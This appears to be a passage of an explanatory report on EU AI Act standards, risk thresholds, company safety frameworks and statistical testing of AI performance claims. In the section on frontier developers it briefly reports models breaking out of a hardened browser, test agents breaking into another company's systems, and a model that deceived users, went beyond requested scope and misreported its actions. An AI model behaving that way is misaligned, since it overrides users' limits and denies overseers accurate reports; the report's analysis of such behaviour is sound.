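In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, 31 August 2025, which the Commission set when it renewed the request in June. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures from that October aimed at having the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

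By October 2026, only one of the standards for the EU AI Act was complete, and the others were still in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. EN 18286 covers the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires, so a company that follows it is presumed to comply on its procedures but not on its system's accuracy.

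The accuracy standard is among those running late. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed no general standard on accuracy or robustness among the major projects, although an earlier Portail Qualité list had included a single draft covering both. Accuracy now has its own draft. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply.

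As of October 2026, general-purpose models had no harmonised standards because the European Commission had not requested any. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, and the code did not come from the standards bodies or go through their procedure. The AI Office can therefore still ask a developer that keeps every commitment in the code to show that doing so satisfies the Act.

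Standards bodies usually sell their texts, so a patient who wants to check whether a hospital followed a standard may have to buy it first. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, which at least gives her grounds to request a copy.

### Methods without pass marks

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out what the standards must contain. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", but its annex requires specifications based on technology, process or methodology. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the annex mostly requires rules about techniques and management rather than results.

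On accuracy, the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels, so providers choose their own. The standards must also ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy", but "appropriate" is the same word that the legislature couldn't define. The Commission does allow the standards to set metrics and defined levels for particular kinds of system where justified.

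The drafts have made little use of that room so far. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026 draft) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils "specified requirements". If the provider wrote those requirements, the system can pass verification however low they are.

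A draft on computer vision from CEN-CENELEC (2026) describes ways to measure performance, including accuracy, precision and recall. The general accuracy draft, according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, will provide requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". One pass mark seems unlikely to suit both emergency triage and loan scoring, so this draft too will probably prescribe methods. The robustness requirement is no more definite. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and the Commission, in its request, only tells the drafters to cover everything in that paragraph.

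To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose two companies test loan-scoring systems on the same 1,000 past borrowers, 50 of whom defaulted. Each system flags the borrowers it predicts will default.

| | System A | System B | A system that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged, out of 950 | 160 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all 1,000 sorted correctly) | 83% | 95% | 95% |
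| Precision (share of flagged people who defaulted) | 20% | 50% | None flagged |
| Recall (share of defaulters flagged) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Company B can advertise 95 per cent accuracy, though a system that never predicted a default would score the same. Company A can advertise that its system catches 80 per cent of defaulters without mentioning the 160 reliable people it would turn away. Both figures are true, but a bank that reads the two sets of instructions cannot tell which system suits it better, because the companies have reported different measures.

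Even with an agreed metric, companies whose systems perform differently could both comply. In the earlier example, a developer's system ranked 85 out of 100 pairs of borrowers correctly. A rival whose system ranked 70 correctly could also comply if it measured that figure properly, declared it and explained in its file why 70 is appropriate.

The supervisor has some grounds for objecting, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. It could ask the rival why its system scores 70 when others on the market score 85. The rival might reply that it tested on harder cases, such as people with no credit history, and it might be right. Unless there is a legal minimum score and a fixed test to settle the question, the supervisor has to win an argument with a company that knows the product better.

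### Why legislators leave the numbers out

Article 15 is hard to turn into a technical requirement partly because it covers so many kinds of system. The same wording applies to systems that mark exams, screen job applicants, assess asylum claims and sort emergency patients. In its request for standards, the Commission concedes that they cannot always address each intended purpose, and asks for a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

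Setting a number in law would also settle a question of values. System A makes 30 fewer bad loans than system B but refuses 150 more reliable people. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a refusal affects someone and who should bear the cost of a default. A legislature could reasonably decide this for loans, but it would have to decide again for exams and asylum. If the law leaves the number out, the provider makes the choice instead, usually with less public debate.

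Legislation is also slow compared with progress in AI. The AI Act took three years to get from proposal to adoption. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, where the success rate rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent in 2026. A legal minimum of 30 per cent would have been out of reach for the best systems in 2025 and too low to be useful by 2026.

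Regulators do set numerical limits where there is an agreed way to measure performance. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 limits a water meter's error to 5 per cent at very low flow rates and, for water no warmer than 30°C, to 2 per cent at ordinary ones. The directive belongs to the same family of product law as the AI Act, with CE marking, harmonised standards and notified bodies, so the legal design does not prevent the EU from setting such limits. A water meter only measures volume, which has an agreed unit, and a laboratory can test it by running a known volume of water through it. But to score the triage system, the hospital would first have to decide which patients were truly urgent, and experienced doctors disagree about that.

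Some AI tasks are closer to the water meter. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, sets limits for fingerprint and face readers. The change log in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023) records that the alliance set the limit for rejecting the rightful user at 5 per cent in 2020. In 2021 it introduced two certificate levels, one allowing fakes such as a photograph or a moulded finger to succeed in at most 15 per cent of cases and the other in at most 7 per cent. Certification is voluntary, so these limits are weaker than legal ones. But they show that numerical limits are workable for an AI product with a narrow task and a repeatable test.

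The Alliance changed its limits on fakes in 2020 and again in 2021, according to the same log, which suggests that a statute is the wrong place for such numbers. A standard is easier to revise than a law, and it can set different numbers for different uses. For example, the European specification described in iTeh Standards' *Personal identification* uses "application profiles", sets of requirements that fit a biometric product to a particular use. The Commission's request explicitly allows AI Act standards for specific biometric uses, so CEN and CENELEC could try thresholds in those standards first.

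### Where in the system a rule should act

Even with a good number, an engineer would not know which part of the system has to enforce it. Koch and Wellbrock reviewed 24 sources on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or placing orders. They concluded that the frameworks from NIST and the international standards bodies state what organisations must achieve but not where a control should act. For example, an organisation learns that large purchases need human approval, but not at which step the software should check the amount, how it should stop the order, or what it should record. Their claim about the international standards rests mainly on public summaries, because the full texts are not freely available. Their sources did not include the AI Act, but Article 15 of the Act has the same gap.

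They do not conclude that every duty should become code. They propose four questions for deciding where a rule belongs:

- **Observability:** can the system detect the relevant event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability:** is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness:** can the software intervene early enough to help, without ruining the task?
- **Attestability:** will the records show afterwards whether the rule held?

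A rule suits automatic enforcement if the first three answers are yes. If any of those answers is no but the records are good, someone can check compliance later. Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to an invented agent that buys supplies for a company. "Buy only from approved vendors" passes easily, since the software can compare the vendor with a list before it sends the order. "Rank suppliers fairly" fails on decidability, so they assign it to human review and periodic audits.

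Article 15's accuracy duty fails the same test at the first question. When the bank's system scores an applicant, nobody can observe whether she will repay, so no software check at that moment can stop an inaccurate score. The bank can instead enforce a substitute, such as "send the case to a loan officer if the system's confidence is below 80 per cent". This rule is precise and easy to inspect, but it protects applicants only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which someone has to establish separately.

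A precise rule can also fail by allowing a prohibited action or blocking a legitimate one. In two of Koch and Wellbrock's variants, the company has the control that its policy calls for. In one, the purchasing agent relies on an out-of-date vendor record and orders from a supplier that the company has not approved. In the other, a blanket block on unlisted vendors stops a legitimate emergency purchase.

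### Rules that the system checks as it runs

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing an organisation's rules in a file that software can read and attaching it to the AI agent. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and one of three results: allow, deny, or refer to a human. The file also lists what the system must log, the performance targets it must meet, and the clauses of the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 that each part of the file supports.

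Mavračić's main example is an agent that makes payments for a bank's customers in Britain. Its three printed rules work roughly as follows:

- **Allow** the payment if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is reasonably trusted, the recipient is not under sanctions, the amount is no more than £2,000 and the customer has paid this recipient before.
- **Refer** it to a human if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, if the customer is sending £1,000 or more to a new recipient, or if there are other warning signs, such as an unexpected location.
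- **Deny** it if the identity check failed, the recipient is under sanctions, or the account looks like one used for laundering money.

This is far more exact than Article 15. An inspector can read the rules, feed in invented payments and see whether the software stops the right ones. Before release, another program, called a validator, checks the file, for instance that its dates make sense and that it names at least one failure serious enough to trigger an immediate review. If someone changes a limit from £2,000 to £20,000, comparing the two versions shows the change.

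Exact rules also make mistakes easier to find. Suppose a customer sends £500 to a new recipient and everything else is in order. The first rule doesn't allow the payment, because the recipient is new. The second doesn't refer it, because the amount is below £1,000, and the third doesn't deny it, because nothing else is wrong. Other rules in the full file may cover the case, but none of the validator checks that Mavračić describes tests for such gaps. The validator also doesn't check whether a rule satisfies the legal clause linked to it.

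The file contains the numbers that the legislature left out. Someone at the bank decided that 0.70 is risky and 0.69 is not. The proposal lets a supervisor see that decision, which is useful, but offers no way to tell whether it was a good one. Mavračić supports the proposal with worked examples from banking, medical triage and military planning, but reports no trial in a working organisation.

Someone must also verify the control itself. Mavračić allows for a separate gateway that intercepts each payment, or for agents that read the file and apply it to themselves. The gateway is easier to trust, because an agent that misreads its instructions may also misread its rules. Either way, an outsider needs evidence that the check ran before the payment went out. Koch and Wellbrock list the minimum record for this: who authorised the agent, which version of the rule applied, what information the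 agent had, what it was about to do, the result of the check, and what then happened outside the system.

A perfect record doesn't show whether the risk score is accurate. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.4, the gateway will allow it because 0.4 is below the 0.70 threshold, and will log that it followed the rule. The bank needs to know how often the score is wrong, which Article 15 leaves to the provider to determine.

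### Too demanding or too vague

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic and says they only gave Brussels more time. Part of this complaint has official support. In recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made those amendments, the European Union accepts that compliance had become "heavier than expected" and blames late standards and late national arrangements.

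Mavračić makes the opposite criticism, that the Act specifies too little, because like the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 it defines what information must exist but not a format that software can check, so compliance still depends on human interpretation and scattered evidence. The missing accuracy levels are a more serious omission, because a machine-readable format would not supply them.

These criticisms are compatible. A small company can spend heavily on risk files, logs and procedures and still not know whether 70 correct rankings out of 100 will satisfy the authorities. Vagueness adds to its costs because it has to pay for legal advice on what a word means. A large competitor can absorb that expense and may prefer a standard it can argue about. Cutting paperwork would answer Raposo's complaint but leave unclear how good a system has to be, while adding thresholds could make the Act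 both stricter and cheaper to follow. Badly chosen thresholds, however, would keep useful systems off the market or give mediocre ones legal protection.

Where nobody can justify a particular pass mark, the standards could still specify how to measure performance. Every seller of loan-scoring software would report the same few figures, including precision and recall, on the same set of past loans. Banks could then compare systems directly, and a supervisor could ask the seller of a weaker system to explain its results. Article 15(2) already requires the Commission to encourage such benchmarks. But sellers might tune their products to the shared loans, which would raise their scores without improving predictions for future applicants.

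## Managing risk and deciding what is acceptable

Even a carefully measured system makes mistakes, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act largely leaves it to providers of high-risk systems to decide how much harm from those mistakes is tolerable. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text), so a rare but fatal error can be as great a risk as a common but minor one.

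### Article 9 step by step

Suppose a public agency builds an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers access to essential services, and the agency is its provider as well as its deployer. Article 9(1) requires the agency to set up a risk management system, which is an organised process rather than a piece of software, and to document it and keep it running. Under Article 9(2), the agency must repeat the following steps throughout the system's life:

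1. **Identify the risks.** The agency lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when staff use the system as intended. One is that the system refuses someone who is entitled to the money.
2. **Estimate and evaluate them.** The agency works out how likely and how serious each harm is, including under misuse that it could reasonably foresee. Busy clerks might, for example, confirm refusals without opening the file.
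3. **Add evidence from use.** Once the system is running, complaints and successful appeals may reveal risks that nobody had thought of.
4. **Choose measures.** The agency decides what to change in response.

Article 9(5) ranks the possible measures. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the staff manual therefore cannot replace a feasible redesign. Before the agency relies on clerks to catch wrong refusals, it should consider designing the system so that it can only approve claims or pass them to a clerk.

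Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A system that perfectly applies cruel benefit rules therefore raises no issue under Article 9. The text is also inconsistent about misuse. Step 4 mentions only the risks from step 1, which arise in intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. A provider could try to exploit this difference to do less about misuse by careless clerks.

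### Who judges the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk left after all these measures. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but the provider has to carry out the process, so the judgement falls to the provider. The draft European standard on risk management also lets the provider set the acceptable level.

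The European Commission's original version of this test required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called unworkable. The paper supported amendments to bring in reasonableness, a comparison of costs and benefits, more involvement of the people affected, and guidance from regulators. The final text partly addresses these concerns by covering only "relevant" residual risks and those that a provider can reasonably reduce, but Article 9 still contains no cost-benefit test and does not require the provider to consult anyone.

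An authority that obtains the agency's technical file can challenge the agency over a hazard missing from the list, an estimate without evidence, ignored complaints, or the use of a warning label where a redesign was feasible. It has much weaker grounds for objecting that the agency accepted too much risk, because Article 9, like Article 15 on accuracy, sets no numerical threshold. The authority would again have to argue from the state of the art. A claimant is in a weaker position than the authority, because Article 11 requires the file to provide information to authorities and notified bodies, not to the public.

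### A worked example: wrongly refused benefits

Suppose the benefits system makes 200,000 decisions a year, and 1 per cent of them refuse someone who qualifies. Clerks review every refusal and, according to the agency's file, catch 80 per cent of these errors.

| | Review catches 80% | Review catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong refusals before review | 2,000 | 2,000 |
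| Wrong refusals that clerks correct | 1,600 | 800 |
| People still wrongly refused | 400 | 1,200 |

If clerks catch 40 per cent of the software's errors instead of 80 per cent, the share that gets past them rises from 20 to 60 per cent and three times as many people are harmed, although the software hasn't changed. A file that describes the software in detail but the clerks' review in one sentence may therefore leave out the main source of risk.

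Of the three inputs, the number of decisions is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the agency's records should show it. The system's error rate and the share of errors that clerks catch are harder to separate, because the logs record only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the logs show that clerks reversed 1,600 refusals last year. This fits the agency's account, in which the system made 2,000 errors and clerks caught 80 per cent of them. It fits equally well with 4,000 errors of which clerks caught 40 per cent, which would have left 2,400 people without money they were owed.

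An inspector with access to case files can test the agency's figures by redoing some of the decisions. If the system refuses 50,000 claims a year before review, a random sample of 1,000 refusals that clerks let stand should contain about 8 wrong ones if the agency's figures are right, or about 24 if clerks catch only 40 per cent of 2,000 errors. This check works better for benefits than for loans, because the law states who qualifies and an expert can often work out the right answer from the file. The inspector could also slip known errors into the clerks' queue and count how many they find, provided nobody warns them.

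Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But a clerk who knows about this bias and has two minutes per file may still confirm nearly everything. The agency can prove that it ran the training course much more easily than it can prove the 80 per cent figure.

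Even if everyone agrees on the figure of 400 wrongful refusals, they may disagree about whether it is acceptable. The agency might point out that clerks working alone used to refuse 1,000 people wrongly. A tenants' group might reply that some of the 400 will lose their homes. It also matters who the 400 are. If 300 of them belong to a group of 10,000 claimants with foreign documents, that group faces a 3 per cent chance of wrongful refusal, compared with about 0.05 per cent for everybody else. The agency could report the 400 without revealing this difference if it defined the hazard broadly as "wrong refusal". An inspector can object to such a definition, because Article 9(5) requires a judgement about each hazard as well as the total.

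### Companies that write their own standards

Developers of the most capable models also judge residual risk, and they write the standard they judge it by. Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a policy on severe risks with thresholds that trigger safeguards, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice built on this approach by holding companies to their own frameworks.

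Regulators may enforce a different framework from the one people argue about. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The company still has its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. If either company broke a promise in its better-known policy, it would not automatically have broken the law.

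#### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. The developer first picks a harm, such as a devastating cyberattack, then works out which abilities a model would need to cause it and tests for them. If the model has them, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. This is close to the process in Article 9, except that most of the measures apply only once the model reaches the threshold.

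OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

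By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have contained the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

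OpenAI responded by training Astra to refuse harmful requests, using monitors that can stop the model, and limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and prepared to release the model.

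The refusal rate alone can't justify that conclusion. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the monitors exist partly to catch people who keep trying. The residual risk depends on how well these layers work together, just as the number of wrongly refused claimants depends on the clerks as well as the software.

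OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, after agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop work after something goes wrong, but the delays to Astra's development and release are better evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour before anything does.

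#### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

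OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product is good evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own standard even when it loses something by doing so. The decision also addresses a risk that a capability threshold would miss, because a model can become more dangerous by becoming less honest, without gaining any new skill.

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI applies its standard consistently. Outsiders can see that the company withheld this model. To know whether any model it released passed narrowly or on lenient terms, they would also need those models' test scores and the score at which OpenAI would have withheld them. Companies also have an interest in publicising a cancelled launch as proof of caution, though in this case The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it.

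#### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it fell behind on safety. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implied promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

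Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still provides for delays if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest rivals can make a strong safety case and that its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation, and an outsider will usually know even less.

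The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke the company's commitments. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and that a footnote in the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They had also doubted that it would ever pause. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought more scrutiny than publishing a report that defends the decision.

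These reports, which Anthropic calls Risk Reports, replace some of what the promise provided. Every three to six months, the company must describe the risk left after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy also allows the company to argue that a model's marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger because similar models exist anyway. This may be true for each of five competing developers even if the total risk to the public is high. Anthropic accepts part of this problem. It promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, and it requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

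One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February it applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by November it also applied if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline pace, provided that automated research plausibly accounted for a substantial part of the increase.

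On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, in its document on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the one to investors concerned a trend rather than a single model.

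A good reason to count expectations is that by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. A small measurement error could also decide whether the threshold is met, since the evaluator METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures for the summer, just short of the factor of 2 in the policy. But forecasts are harder to check than results. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected speed-up.

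Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed reports. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had met a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. The November statement fits that account, because the company made it when the consequences were milder. One case can't prove the point, but it suggests a dilemma for any developer that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. The developer is less likely to admit crossing it if the consequences are heavy, but making them lighter also reduces the protection they provide.

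### Should companies write the standard?

One argument for letting developers decide what risk is acceptable is that they know their systems well. OpenAI's staff could test Astra during development and knew which safeguards they could build. They could also act quickly. OpenAI tightened its requirements within weeks, whereas the European standards for high-risk systems are more than a year late. A fixed rule would have become outdated in this period. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

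The same freedom lets a company revise the standard by which others judge it. Anthropic's policy page lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). If a bank could raise its own limit on defaults from 3 to 5 per cent after a bad year, it would never break its rule, and its supervisor would learn little from its record of compliance.

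Separate standards also make companies hard to compare. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. An outsider can't tell from these two decisions alone whether Anthropic had better safeguards or had set itself an easier test.

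Publishing each revision helps because it shows what the company removed. Anthropic promises to record the changes, and its board must approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic also plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the procedures reduced any risk. A regulator could go further, without writing the standard itself, by holding each model to the version in force when testing began. A company could then improve its framework for the next model but not loosen it for one that had just failed.

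The company would still decide whether its safety case is good enough. Anthropic recommends that third parties make this decision for all relevant frontier developers. Under its own February policy, however, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the decision.

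## Testing a performance claim

Whoever decides how many errors are acceptable, outsiders can check that decision only if the provider states the system's error rate in a form that a test could contradict. Article 9(8) of the AI Act partly meets this need by requiring providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Providers must therefore choose the measure and the pass mark before they see the results. The Act does not explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. A reasonable reading is that the pass mark should include how confident the provider must be, for example 95 per cent confident that the system sorts at least 90 per cent of patients correctly.

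Under Article 13(3), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the instructions for use that a provider gives deployers must state the accuracy level against which the system was tested and "which can be expected", along with any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance on particular groups of people. The word "expected" makes the figure a prediction about future patients, which requires more evidence than a report of past results. Yet Article 13 does not require a margin of error, and neither article sets a minimum number of test cases.

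### Stating a claim that could turn out false

If the hospital in Lyon says only that its triage system is "92 per cent accurate", nobody can show that the claim is wrong, because the hospital can always reply that it meant a different kind of patient or mistake. To be checkable, a claim needs six parts.

| Part | The hospital's claim | What the hospital could do if it left this out |
|---|---|---|
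| System version | Version 3.1, with its prompts, settings and model host on record | Test one version and use another |
| Task | Suggest one of five urgency levels from the nurse's intake note | Test the easier task of separating urgent from non-urgent patients |
| Population | Adults arriving at this emergency department | Leave out patients who speak little French |
| Metric | Share of patients who get the level that three senior doctors agreed on | Count a suggestion as correct if it is only one level off |
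| Threshold | At least 90% | Choose the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Confidence | The whole 95% interval lies above 90% | Pass by luck |

A model's version number does not fully identify the system being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the EU, Britain and the United States, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document warns that two companies hosting the same language model may deliver materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the model to save money. It therefore advises evaluators to record the host, the exact code and all the settings as well as the model's version.

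### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 500 past patients and gets 460 right, which is 92 per cent. This looks like a pass, but a different 500 patients would have produced a slightly different score. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval allows for that:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of cases)

For 500 cases the margin is 2.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 89.6 to 94.4 per cent. The true accuracy could therefore be just under 90 per cent, and the test does not show that the system meets the threshold. The same score on 2,000 cases does show this, because the margin falls to 1.2 points and the interval runs from 90.8 to 93.2 per cent. If the hospital repeated the sampling and testing many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

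The choice of formula can decide a close case. A hospital that only cares how low the accuracy might be can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which raises the lower limit for 500 cases to 90.004 per cent, just enough to pass. But the formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives a fail. A system with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would get 460 or more right about one time in 13, while 95 per cent confidence allows only one in 20. The test plan should therefore name the method of calculation as well as the threshold.

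A small test can also fail a good system. If the true accuracy is 92 per cent, the system has only about a 40 per cent chance of passing a test of 500 cases, compared with about 90 per cent for a test of 2,000. The hospital can calculate these chances before it collects any data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the size of a test.

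Each group needs its own interval. If the 2,000 patients include 100 older women with heart attacks and the system gets 92 of them right, the interval for that group is 86.7 to 97.3 per cent. The hospital could truthfully say that the system passed overall without knowing much about how well it works for the patients in whom the doctor noticed the problem.

### How related cases and repeated attempts mislead

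The formula assumes that each case is independent of the others. Suppose the 2,000 intake notes come from 400 patients who each visited five times. If the system misreads one of a patient's notes, it will probably misread the others, so those five notes carry less information than five notes from different patients. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between their results. With five notes per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 2,000 notes carry as much information as about 667 independent ones. The interval widens to between 89.9 and 94.1 per cent, so the system no longer passes.

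Running the same cases again doesn't solve this. A language model can give different answers to the same note, and repeated runs average out that randomness. But they don't add patients, so running 100 notes 20 times each is a poor substitute for running 2,000 notes.

A provider can also contaminate a test by using it to improve the system. If engineers adjust the prompt until the score on the test cases goes up, part of the gain comes from fitting those cases. The AI Act distinguishes validation data, which developers use for tuning, from testing data, which they use for an independent evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to keep them separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" when evaluators try to get the best out of a model. It suggests a handful of cases for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the data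 for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. It offers these shares only as a starting point. They would leave a hospital with 2,000 labelled notes 400 to 600 for the final test, too few to show that a system scoring 92 per cent is better than 90 per cent.

Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect. Suppose the contractor builds ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and tests each on a fresh set of 500 patients. The chance that at least one scores 92 per cent or more is slightly above 50 per cent. If the contractor reports only that version, the conclusion can be wrong even though every number in the report is correct. The contractor should test the chosen version again on new patients, or require much stronger evidence for each version, such as 99.5 per cent confidence instead of 95.

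Some metrics build this selection in. Evaluators of language models often allow k attempts at each case and count a success if any attempt is right, a metric called pass@k. A system that gets a case right 70 per cent of the time would score 99.8 per cent with five independent attempts, though it would get all five right only 17 per cent of the time. Pass@k makes sense when someone can easily pick out the right answer, as with computer code that either runs or doesn't. The triage nurse sees one suggestion and can't tell whether it is right, so the relevant figure for her is 70 per cent.

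An average also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same cases each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs per task, and reports that AI agents given the same task under identical conditions frequently produced different outcomes. Two agents with equal accuracy may therefore need different treatment. A hospital whose agent always fails on notes about chest pain can send those notes straight to a doctor, but it can't do this if the agent fails on different notes each time.

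### What NIST recommends

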